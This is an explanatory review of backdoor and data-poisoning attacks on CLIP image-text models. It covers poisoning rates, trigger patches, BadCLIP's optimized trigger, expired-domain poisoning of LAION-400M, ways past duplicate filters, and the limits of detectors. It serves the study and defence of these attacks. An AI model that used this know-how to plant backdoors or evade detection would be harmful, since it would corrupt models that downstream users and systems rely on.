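# Backdoor attacks on CLIP during pre-training and how well they can be detected

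## How CLIP is trained and what a backdoor in it does

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that an image and a fitting description of it get similar numerical representations. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021, and developers have since used such models to build image search, classifiers and chatbots that can read images. The models are trained on captioned images from the web, and OpenAI used hundreds of millions of them. Carlini and Terzis (2021) pointed out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that no human reviews the data before training starts.

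Backdoor attacks exploit either this or the habit of downloading finished models from strangers. A backdoor is a learned rule that maps any input containing a particular pattern (the trigger) to a result chosen by the attacker (the target). The model treats inputs without the trigger normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers have found some backdoors in CLIP with standard outlier statistics, but other backdoors have evaded detectors designed to catch them. Whether a backdoor is detected seems to depend a good deal on how the attacker introduced it and what the defender can examine.

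### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in some versions), and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. A program can therefore measure the similarity between any image and any text as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

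At each training step the computer draws a batch of N image-caption pairs and calculates the similarity s<sub>ij</sub> of every image i with every caption j. Only N of those N² numbers belong to real pairs. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is low when each real pair beats the mismatches around it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

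The first fraction is the share of image i's weight that falls on its own caption, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the share of caption i's weight that falls on its own image, out of all the images. People call the loss symmetric because it includes both directions. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes these shares.

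Suppose a batch holds three pairs, with τ = 0.1 and these made-up similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a yellow car" | "a bunch of bananas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| car photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| banana photo | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Dividing the dog photo's row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, so the photo's own caption gets 0.844 of the weight. The photo's loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.844, which is 0.170. The car photo has a higher loss, 0.408, because it is fairly similar to the banana caption. The banana photo's loss is also 0.170, and the three losses average 0.249. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.170, 0.240 and 0.349, which average 0.253. The overall loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.251. Guessing with equal weight on all three options would give a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

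In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs in far bigger batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions. Their temperature started at 0.07 and could not fall below 0.01. At 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a caption's weight by about 22,000, compared with 2.7 in the toy batch.

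### What people do with the trained model

CLIP is trained without a list of categories. To use it as a classifier, a user writes the candidate labels as captions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a ship"), embeds the captions and the picture, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it takes no further training. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of the images correctly this way, using 80 phrasings for each label.

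A linear probe uses only the image encoder. The user freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting embeddings. For retrieval, which uses no classes, a search program embeds the query and ranks stored images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's.

Builders of larger systems also reuse the whole image encoder. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, give the example of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. Its makers took a pre-trained CLIP image encoder and kept it frozen during their own training, so anything an attacker had hidden in the encoder would still be there afterwards. It is less clear how much harm it would do there, because such systems use the encoder's much longer internal states instead of the short final embedding. When Liu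 and Zhang planted Carlini and Terzis's kind of backdoor in two CLIP encoders, triggered photos barely moved toward the picture chosen as the target. In the best case, the average similarity rose from 0.232 to 0.265.

### A patch that makes any photo a banana

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use an example common in this literature, in which the trigger is a 16-by-16-pixel patch and the target is "banana". The patch covers about half a percent of a 224-by-224 image. After a successful attack, the model still places a clean photo of a ship nearest to "a photo of a ship". If the patch is pasted onto that photo, or onto one of a dog or a church, the model places the image nearest to "a photo of a banana".

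To teach the model this, the attacker pastes the patch on ordinary photos and replaces their captions with ones about bananas. Suppose a patched ship photo replaces the banana photo in the toy batch, and its similarities to the dog, car and banana captions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.00. The banana caption then gets only 9% of the weight, and the photo's term in the loss is 2.41, compared with 0.17 for the genuine banana photo. At a temperature of 0.01, the term would be about 20. Training changes the encoders to shrink that term. Across many poisoned pairs with unrelated photos, the patch is the only visual feature that reliably appears with banana captions.

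The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that are poisoned. Carlini and Terzis needed as few as 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, a rate of 0.01%. Rates are hard to compare across studies, though, because 0.01% means 50 pairs in a dataset of 500,000 and 40,000 pairs in OpenAI's dataset of 400 million.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target, and by the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model trained the same way, so clean accuracy means little without that comparison. One of Huang and colleagues' backdoored models has a clean accuracy of 17.0% on ImageNet, but they trained it on only about 2.3 million pairs, which probably explains most of the gap between its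 accuracy and OpenAI's figure. ASR also depends on how the model is used. Carlini and Terzis found that the trigger could work in zero-shot classification and fail under a linear probe.

Targeted poisoning is a similar attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks one photo, say of a ship, and pairs copies of it with captions about bananas, aiming to make the model misclassify only that photo.

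### Who the attacker is

A data-poisoning attacker can only add or alter training pairs. The victim chooses the network, runs the training and may clean the data first. Such an attack is plausible on web data because, as Huang and colleagues note, curators of large datasets typically keep only a list of links to the images. Whoever controls the page behind a link can change the image.

A training-control attacker also runs the training, so they can choose the loss, and releases the finished model for others to download. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in text encoders, describes a loss with two terms. One pulls the embeddings of triggered inputs onto the target, and the other keeps the embeddings of ordinary inputs where the clean model had put them. The attacker can also test the model against known detectors and retrain it before release.

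Some attacks fall between the two. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) optimise a trigger against OpenAI's model, then fine-tune the model themselves using that trigger. But they keep the standard CLIP loss and argue that the poisoned dataset alone would be enough for a data-poisoning attack.

The word "pre-training" does not reliably indicate which route an attack takes. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that attack, describes both routes as control over pre-training. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes poisoning pairs "during pretraining", but its experiments start with a CLIP model already trained with OpenAI's method and fine-tune it on small image collections, with a trigger on 10% of the images. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an unrelated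 attack with the same name, says explicitly that existing attacks fine-tune the entire pre-trained model.

The difference is large in practice. Carlini and Terzis made 30 passes over 3 million pairs, or about 90 million showings, of which 9,000 were poisoned at the 0.01% rate. The 2024 BadCLIP experiment made 10 passes over 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, or 15,000 poisoned showings among 5 million, and its model could already recognize bananas before this training began. A detector's success in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the other.

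### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the training pairs, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use.

To search the training pairs, a defender needs the pairs and an encoder to compute their embeddings. Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls the training but doesn't know the poisoning rate, the trigger or the target. This defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, then scores the pairs by that model's embeddings. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give their defender ready-made encoders instead. Both defenders can then remove the suspicious pairs and train on the rest. Wang and colleagues object that training datasets are usually private, and most people who download a model indeed can't use this method for that reason. An attacker who controls the training also has no reason to hand over the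 poisoned data.

Inspecting the finished model requires its weights. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, assume that the inspector has little or none of the original training data and does not know the attacker's target. Their method still needs some clean images. It judges whether the model as a whole has a backdoor but does not repair it.

Screening inputs can work with the least access. The defender in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study has no weights or clean reference data, and can only send images to the model and read the embeddings it returns. The defender masks one part of an image at a time to find which part changes the embedding most. This screening has to run on every image for as long as the model is in use. Wang and colleagues add that such methods rely on a known difference between triggered and ordinary inputs, which a defender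 may not have.

Detectors that score pairs or inputs are usually judged by their AUC, the chance that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Even a detector with a high AUC can flag far more clean items than poisoned ones. Suppose 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, and a detector catches all 300 but also flags 1% of the clean pairs. It flags about 30,300 pairs, and 99% of them are harmless. Deleting them all would lose only about 1% of the dataset, but the flags are not much use as proof that an attack took place. Chen and colleagues also report the share of clean pairs that their detector flags when the threshold is loose enough to catch every poisoned one.

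### No list of labels to check

CLIP is harder to inspect for backdoors than an ordinary image classifier because it has no fixed list of labels to check. For each label in a classifier, Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign that label to images of everything else. This kind of search is called trigger inversion. If the pattern for "banana" is far smaller than the patterns for the other labels, "banana" is probably the target. CLIP outputs an embedding instead of a label, and the target can be anything that fits in a caption, including phrases that nobody would think to test.

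A defender could build a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Feng and colleagues tried this on a small image-only encoder in which they had planted a backdoor with a picture of the digit one as its target. They trained three classifiers on the same encoder's embeddings. Neural Cleanse flagged the classifier for house numbers, which had "one" among its labels, with an anomaly score of 2.18 against a cutoff of 2. It did not flag the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, which scored 1.23 and 1.49. One encoder is weak evidence, and 2.18 is barely above the cutoff, but the scan fairly clearly missed the backdoor in the other two classifiers because their labels did not include the target.

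Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that such scanners do not apply to zero-shot use because there is no classifier to scan. A defender can write down a thousand labels and scan those, and Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger from CLIP models with an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. But they already had a suspicious caption to use as the target. A defender without one needs a test that works for any target, so Feng and colleagues search for a small patch that makes unrelated images resemble one another.

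## Experiments that poison the training data from the start

Most earlier work on backdoors studied classifiers trained on labelled images, and the attacks often required poisoning about 1% of the training data. Carlini and Terzis estimated that attacking CLIP at the rates used in those attacks would mean altering about a million images, which they considered unrealistic. They asked whether 100 to 10,000 times fewer would be enough. They say the attack required no new technique. Their contribution was to train more than 200 CLIP models on poisoned data and measure the result.

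### How the attack works

The attacker controls both the image and the caption of each poisoned pair, but doesn't control how a user later applies the model and never sees the labelled data on which that user might train a linear probe. The attacker aims to corrupt the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis say they also succeeded in attacking the text encoder, but they give no results for it.

For targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one photo x′ with captions c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, which all fit the wrong label:

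$$(x', c_1),\ (x', c_2),\ \ldots,\ (x', c_n)$$

For a backdoor, each caption goes with a different photo, and every photo has the patch bd pasted onto it, which the sign ⊕ denotes:

$$(x_1 \oplus bd,\ c_1),\ (x_2 \oplus bd,\ c_2),\ \ldots,\ (x_n \oplus bd,\ c_n)$$

The simple way to get captions is to search the training data for the label. A search for "basketball" finds captions about players and dunks, but also "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes something else. The attack still works because most of the captions fit. The attacker can also use the 80 phrasings that OpenAI wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball". This assumes the attacker knows more, since the poisoned captions are then the same sentences that the victim will later compare with images. In their backdoor experiments, Carlini and Terzis gave up this advantage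 and used only captions from the training data.

### Why the captions have to vary

A network that learns from fixed labels can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how it represents the image. CLIP can also change how it represents the caption, because its text encoder learns too. Suppose a patched photo of a ship has the caption "a bunch of bananas". The loss falls if the photo's embedding moves toward the caption's, if the caption's moves toward the photo's, or if both move. Only the photo's movement helps the attacker. If only the caption's embedding moves, "a bunch of bananas" ends up near patched photos, but "a photo of a banana" may stay where it was, in which case the zero-shot classifier still labels the photo as a ship.

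Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions. Fitting 300 of them by changing the text encoder would require moving 300 embeddings. Changing the image encoder only requires linking one visual feature to the region where banana captions already lie. Genuine banana photos probably help too, because they keep pulling the embeddings of banana captions back toward those of banana images.

The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it, since none of their experiments compares varied captions with a single caption repeated 300 times. Two later studies give indirect support. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, compared poisoned models with clean ones and found that poisoning changed the image embeddings more than the text embeddings. The attack worked better when they trained only the image encoder on the poisoned data than when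 they trained only the text encoder, and it worked best when they trained both. However, they were fine-tuning a trained model, and the text encoder may be able to change more when training starts from scratch.

The other supporting evidence comes from *ToxicTextCLIP*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch and used machine-generated poisoned captions. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 18 of 24 photos with a standard text generator, and for 23 of 24 when they made the generator produce more varied captions and discarded near-repeats. The argument predicts such an increase, but the result doesn't show which encoder had changed.

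### The main results

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP on two datasets of captioned web images. Conceptual Captions has 3 million image-caption pairs, and the other dataset was a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos. They used CLIP's default image encoder, a standard convolutional network called ResNet-50, and trained for 30 passes through the data in batches of 1,024. Training one model took about 100 GPU hours on Conceptual Captions and about 600 on YFCC. These training times limited almost every later choice they made.

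Several targeted attacks can share a model because each concerns a different photo, so 32 models were enough for the targeted-attack experiment. Each backdoor needs its own model, so the backdoor experiment used 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. Training all 96 took about 10,000 processor hours.

They print the three rates as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, but the lowest is almost certainly a misprint for 0.005%. Their graph of the results starts at 150 poisoned examples and ends at 1,500, and 150 examples are 0.005% of a dataset of 3 million. The printed rate would mean only 15 examples, so quoting it understates the number of poisoned examples in the weakest setting by a factor of ten.

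Targeted poisoning required very few poisoned pairs. With three among 3 million, the model picked the attacker's label for the chosen photo from 1,000 ImageNet labels 40% of the time. On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. These figures are rough because, with 32 models, their standard error is 7 to 9 percentage points.

The backdoor needed about a hundred times as many pairs as targeted poisoning. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the training data, it reached an ASR of about 50% in zero-shot classification. It probably needed more pairs because a targeted attack only requires the model to memorise a photo in the training data, whereas a backdoor has to work on new photos. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy than normal.

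A 50% success rate is well below the near-perfect success that people often associate with this attack. That reputation comes more from Huang and colleagues, who reached 100% at the same poisoning rate with their own training settings. Their poisoned captions followed fixed templates like those of the zero-shot classifier, an advantage that Carlini and Terzis had given up. This difference may explain much of the gap.

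In targeted poisoning, an attack either fooled both the zero-shot classifier and a linear probe or fooled neither, but the backdoor could fool the zero-shot classifier without affecting the probe. Carlini and Terzis leave this difference for others to explain. Perhaps the probe, which learns from 50,000 clean labelled images, gives little weight to the direction in which the patch pushes an embedding.

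### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models per setting would have taken too much compute for a wider set of experiments, so Carlini and Terzis switched to the backdoor z-score, a steadier measure that needs only eight models. It compares how similar images are to one another with and without the patch.

Carlini and Terzis measured the similarity between the image embeddings of many pairs of unrelated photos, using a model whose training data was 0.01% poisoned. The similarities were normally distributed, with an average of about 0.1. When they pasted the backdoor patch on both photos in each pair, the average rose to 0.78. They describe this as five standard deviations above what one would expect, which is a z-score of 5.

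Their printed formula doesn't give that number. It takes the difference between the two averages and divides it by the variance of the ordinary similarities:

$$\frac{\text{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd)\rangle - \text{mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\text{Var}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

Here f is the image encoder, and u and v are two photos. The difference is 0.68. If that equals five standard deviations, one standard deviation is 0.136 and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing 0.68 by the variance gives roughly 37. The reported z-scores run from near 0 to 5.9, so the divisor was evidently the standard deviation and the printed formula has the wrong symbol. The results stand, but anyone who programs the formula as printed will get numbers that can't be compared with the reported ones.

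A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't include the target. A high z-score means that patched images are embedded close together, but this could in principle be in the wrong place. Carlini and Terzis defend the measure by showing that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity. That supports the claim that patched images share a label, but the label needn't be "banana". They go too far in treating the score as a direct measure of attack success, since at 0.01% a z-score of about 5 went with an ASR of only about 50%.

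### What makes the backdoor stronger or weaker

The position of the patch mattered in a way they hadn't expected. They compared patches fixed in the upper left corner with patches placed at random, at five poisoning rates from 0.0025% to 0.05%, using eight models for each combination. With 75 poisoned pairs, the z-score was 2.5 for the fixed corner and nearly zero for random positions, which fitted their guess that a patch in a fixed place is easier to learn.

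Above about 300 pairs, the randomly placed patch became more effective than the fixed one. Adding pairs hardly helped the fixed patch but made the random one much stronger, and it then worked wherever the patch sat in the test image. A backdoor trained with the patch in a fixed corner weakened when the test patch moved. Presumably the model can rely on a rule about that corner if the patch never appears elsewhere, but has to learn the patch itself if the position varies. The 50% ASR comes from the fixed corner, so an attacker with more than 300 pairs could probably do better.

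With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack failed when the patch was 2 by 2 pixels, began to work at 4 by 4, and grew stronger up to 16 by 16. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and the attack may have weakened at 32 by 32.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The experiments only shrank the model, because larger ones cost too much, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes. The type of network may also matter as much as its size. Huang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate that worked and settled on 0.01% for the patch with ResNet-50 but 0.1% with ViT-B/16, a larger, transformer-based image encoder. Their search was coarse, though, so the true difference could be well below tenfold.

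### A fixed count or a fixed share

The experiment on dataset size matters most for real CLIP models, which train on far more than 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed at 75 or 300 and varied the number of clean ones. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score held steady as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, but with 75 it stayed high up to a million pairs and then fell. They concluded that once a dataset contains enough poisoned pairs, adding clean ones doesn't weaken the attack.

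If so, the count is what matters, and 300 pairs might be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 400 million. But the same results fit another explanation, which becomes visible when each count is written as a share:

| Pairs in the dataset | 75 poisoned pairs | 300 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15%, strong | 0.6%, strong |
| 1 million | 0.0075%, strong | 0.03%, strong |
| 2 million | 0.00375%, weaker | 0.015%, strong |
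| 3 million | 0.0025%, weaker | 0.01%, strong |

All the weak results occurred at shares below 0.0075%, and the series with 300 pairs never goes that low. The attack with 300 pairs might also have begun to fail in a dataset of 8 million, where they make up 0.00375%. The table therefore can't show whether there is a minimum share, but it does show that the share stops mattering once it is high enough, since a sixtyfold change made no difference to the attack with 300 pairs.

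For a dataset the size of OpenAI's, an attacker would need a few hundred poisoned pairs if success depends on their number. If it depends on their share of the dataset, and the required share is somewhere between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, the attacker would need 15,000 to 30,000.

Most later experiments don't separate the number of poisoned pairs from the poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack on two larger datasets, with an ASR of 100% on Conceptual 12M (about 12 million pairs) and 96.9% on RedCaps. They held the rate at 0.01%, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) put a backdoor into the model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs, but did so by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of poison scattered through the original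 400 million.

Yao and colleagues fixed the poisoning rate and varied the size of the dataset. Attack success rose quickly as the number of poisoned pairs grew, then flattened out. They took this as evidence that the number matters, since success should have stayed level if only the rate did. The result is decent evidence that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs, but it can't rule out a minimum rate as well, because the rate never changed.

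Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), however, remark in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that attacks succeed more often when the model is trained on their 1 million pairs than on the 3 million that Carlini and Terzis used.

Only one of these experiments trained from scratch at the scale of the original CLIP. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million pairs. They simulated an attacker who spends at most $1,000 on expired web domains and can then replace the images hosted there but not their captions. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 pairs with that word in the caption and replaced every image with the same unrelated photo. The finished model assigned six of the ten photos to the attacker's label. In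 a parallel test, they put ten harmless photos under captions marked as unsafe to fool the filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and nine of the ten attacks worked.

The 1,000 poisoned pairs for each photo make up 0.00025% of the dataset, the figure given in the main text. The figure in the appendix, 0.000025%, is ten times too low. All twenty attacks were on the same model, so about 20,000 pairs were poisoned in total, or 0.005% of the dataset.

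This was targeted poisoning, with no trigger, so it belongs beside the other targeted results. The table includes one more figure from Yao and colleagues, for an older attack that they ran as a baseline and that uses existing captions:

| Dataset | Pairs | Poisoned pairs per photo | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC subset | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
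| Conceptual Captions sample | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 62.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The number of poisoned pairs doesn't explain these results well on its own. Fifteen pairs did worse than three did in a dataset one-fifth the size, and 1,000 pairs in LAION did no better than 35 in the sample of 1 million, which was 400 times smaller. The share of poisoned pairs doesn't explain them well either, because it was 14 times higher in that sample than in LAION, yet the attacks had about the same success. Most likely, an attacker needs more poisoned pairs as the dataset grows, but less than proportionally more.

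That reading is shaky, though, because six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The studies also differ in image encoder, batch size, number of passes and choice of captions, and nobody tried 100 or 300 pairs on LAION-400M. The dataset matters too. When Yao and colleagues put triggers in the captions instead of the images, they needed 75 to 250 poisoned pairs in a million-pair sample of YFCC to match what 50 to 75 achieved in a Conceptual Captions sample of the same size. They attribute this to YFCC's noisier captions, which could also explain why the 15 pairs did so poorly there.

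The best evidence that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data poisoned to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

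It is uncertain how far this carries over to CLIP. Souly and colleagues enlarged the models along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the shrinking share of poisoned examples. When they kept the model size fixed in these runs, the amount of data varied only fourfold. Real CLIP datasets are more than a hundred times the size of Conceptual Captions, and the models haven't always grown in proportion. CLIP's loss also compares each image-caption pair with the others in its batch, unlike a language model's loss.

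Adding clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When test images of those four digits carried the patch, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, because the shapes of those digits no longer predicted the label 7 and only the patch did. CLIP's training data always contain many clean photos, so adding more would probably have a smaller effect. In experiments on language models, Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

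Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a few hundred patched images among several hundred million pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in a CLIP model trained from scratch. The answer matters to defenders as well as attackers. If 300 poisoned pairs among 400 million are enough, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean pairs would raise about 4 million false alarms while catching at most 300 poisoned pairs.

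### An attack that did not hide

Carlini and Terzis did not test whether their attack could be detected, and they made no attempt to hide it. The trigger is an easily visible black-and-white checkerboard, and the captions don't match the photos. In targeted poisoning, the same photo appears repeatedly with different captions. The high z-score is also a clue, because it means the trained model gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding once they carry the patch. A later detector's success against this attack therefore doesn't show that it would catch an attack designed to be hidden.

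"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" discusses only one safeguard, removing duplicate images, which dataset builders do to reduce noise. The paper argues that an attacker can get past an exact-match filter by adding a little random noise to each copy or changing a few words in the captions. It states that this doesn't weaken the attack, but gives no figures. It also argues that smarter duplicate filters would probably fail too, because an attacker can search for small changes to an image that fool whatever network does the matching. Duplicate removal mainly matters for targeted poisoning, since the backdoor attack uses a different photo for every pair. The builders of LAION-400M filtered its pairs with CLIP, but this doesn't stop the attack on that dataset, because the attacker swaps images after the check.

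Carlini and Terzis wrote that nobody can review millions of pairs by hand, but that an automatic method might still pick out the poisoned ones. They called for research on such methods. Their example came from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Carlini had already found that poisoned images in this setting can be identified by how the model's predictions on them change during training.

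## Experiments that add a backdoor to a trained model

In the 2024 BadCLIP attack, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP model on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target. They poisoned 1,500 of the pairs, or 0.3%, which is thirty times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor reached an ASR of about 50%. Poisoning 0.3% of OpenAI's own dataset would take 1.2 million pairs.

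Jia, Liu and Gong had already published a way to add a backdoor to a finished encoder in 2022. Their method, BadEncoder, retrains an image encoder so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to one the attacker has picked. Liang and colleagues adopted its assumption that the attacker runs the training and releases the model, but they put most of their effort into the trigger.

### A trigger computed for the model

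Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard has no connection to the target at first, so training has to create all of it. In BadCLIP, much of the connection exists before the poisoning starts. The attacker freezes OpenAI's model and adjusts the pixels of a small patch until photos that carry it lie close to bananas in the embedding space. The attacker then pastes the patch onto the 1,500 photos and starts changing the model.

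In the toy batch from earlier, the patched ship photo had a similarity of 0.00 to the banana caption, and its term in the loss was 2.41. Suppose a computed patch raises that similarity to 0.30. The banana caption then gets 67% of the weight and the term falls to 0.41, although the model hasn't changed. Training has less loss to remove, so the model's weights should move less. Liang and colleagues expected these smaller changes to make the backdoor harder to detect and erase, and they motivate the design with an argument from Bayes' rule.

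The loss used to search for the patch has a text part and an image part. The text part is CLIP's image-to-text loss, applied to patched photos and banana captions. It is low when each patched photo is more similar to its banana caption than to the other captions in the batch.

The image part compares two distances, written here as d:

$$\max\big(0,\ d(\text{patched photo},\ \text{banana photo}) - d(\text{patched photo},\ \text{original photo}) + \text{margin}\big)$$

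The first distance moves the embedding of a patched photo toward that of a real banana photo, and the second moves it away from the embedding of the same photo without the patch. Once the patched photo is closer to the banana photo than to the unpatched original by the chosen margin, the expression is zero and no longer affects the patch.

The image part is there because a photo can be closer to banana captions than to any others without being close to photos of bananas. A defender who fine-tunes the model on clean data will probably use some real banana photos. If the model represents triggered images much like those photos, fine-tuning on the photos should do little to undo the backdoor.

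The poisoned captions are real banana captions from the dataset, so they vary, as Carlini and Terzis's did. The attacker also selects the photos. A third are photos that the model nearly classifies as bananas, a third are as unlike bananas as possible, and the rest are random. This selection raised the result without a defense only slightly, from 98.62% to 98.81%.

### Success without a defence

Liang and colleagues compared BadCLIP with older attacks, which they planted in the same OpenAI model. Most of the older attacks were designed for ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet for zero-shot classification and for a linear probe trained on 50,000 clean images.

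| Attack | Trigger | Zero-shot ASR | Linear-probe ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a fixed patch | 96.34% | 0.18% |
| Blended | a faint pattern over the whole image | 97.69% | 0.05% |
| SIG | regular stripes | 80.38% | 0.01% |
| SSBA | a nearly invisible pattern that differs between images | 50.28% | 0.02% |
| TrojVQA | a patch from an attack on visual question answering | 98.21% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | a patch computed for the model | 98.81% | 99.14% |

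An ordinary patch does almost as well as BadCLIP in the zero-shot test, so those results are little evidence for the new design. Removing parts of the design also made little difference. The ASR was 98.52% with only the text part of the loss and 97.17% with only the image part. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a trained CLIP model seems to learn almost any clearly visible trigger. BadCLIP's advantages are its linear-probe results and its ability to survive clean fine-tuning.

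Another baseline, based on Yang, He and colleagues' poisoning of multimodal encoders, reached only 0.16%. That comparison is probably unfair. Liang and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that their version put the trigger only on cat photos, so the training data did little to teach the model to respond to the trigger on other images.

Clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 58.60%, and the other attacks caused similar losses. The 59.69% appears to be the accuracy of OpenAI's original model. A fairer baseline would be the same model fine-tuned on 500,000 unpoisoned pairs, since fine-tuning on a smaller and narrower dataset can lower accuracy by itself. The backdoor may therefore have lowered accuracy by less than 1.09 points.

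### Whether the poisoned data would be enough

Liang and colleagues write that BadCLIP "can effortlessly manifest as a data poisoning attack", in which the attacker publishes the 500,000 pairs and a victim trains on them. An attacker can compute the patch from OpenAI's public model, without access to the victim's model, which supports the claim. So does the training step's use of the standard loss, which the victim would use anyway.

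The claim holds almost by construction for a victim who fine-tunes OpenAI's model, because the victim would be repeating the experiment. It is much less certain for a victim who trains from scratch, which the paper's main text does not test. A new model starts with random weights, so at first its representation of the computed patch would be no closer to that of a banana than a checkerboard's would be. The patch might become banana-like to the model during training if different networks learn to respond to the same features of it. Otherwise it would presumably work like an ordinary patch, which would probably succeed at 0.3%, but without any benefit from the careful design.

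In the nearest test, a defender received the poisoned dataset, used OpenAI's clean model to choose and remove 2,000 suspicious pairs, and then fine-tuned that same model on the remaining pairs. BadCLIP's ASR was still 89.03%, compared with 70.01% for BadNets. The defender ran the training in this test, but started from the model for which the attacker had computed the patch.

### Why the linear probe separates the attacks

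In zero-shot classification, a triggered photo of a ship only has to be more similar to "a photo of a banana" than to the other 999 captions. To fool a linear probe trained on clean photos, its embedding has to fall in the region that the probe classifies as banana. The image part of BadCLIP's loss pushes the embeddings of triggered photos toward that region, which most likely explains the 99.14%.

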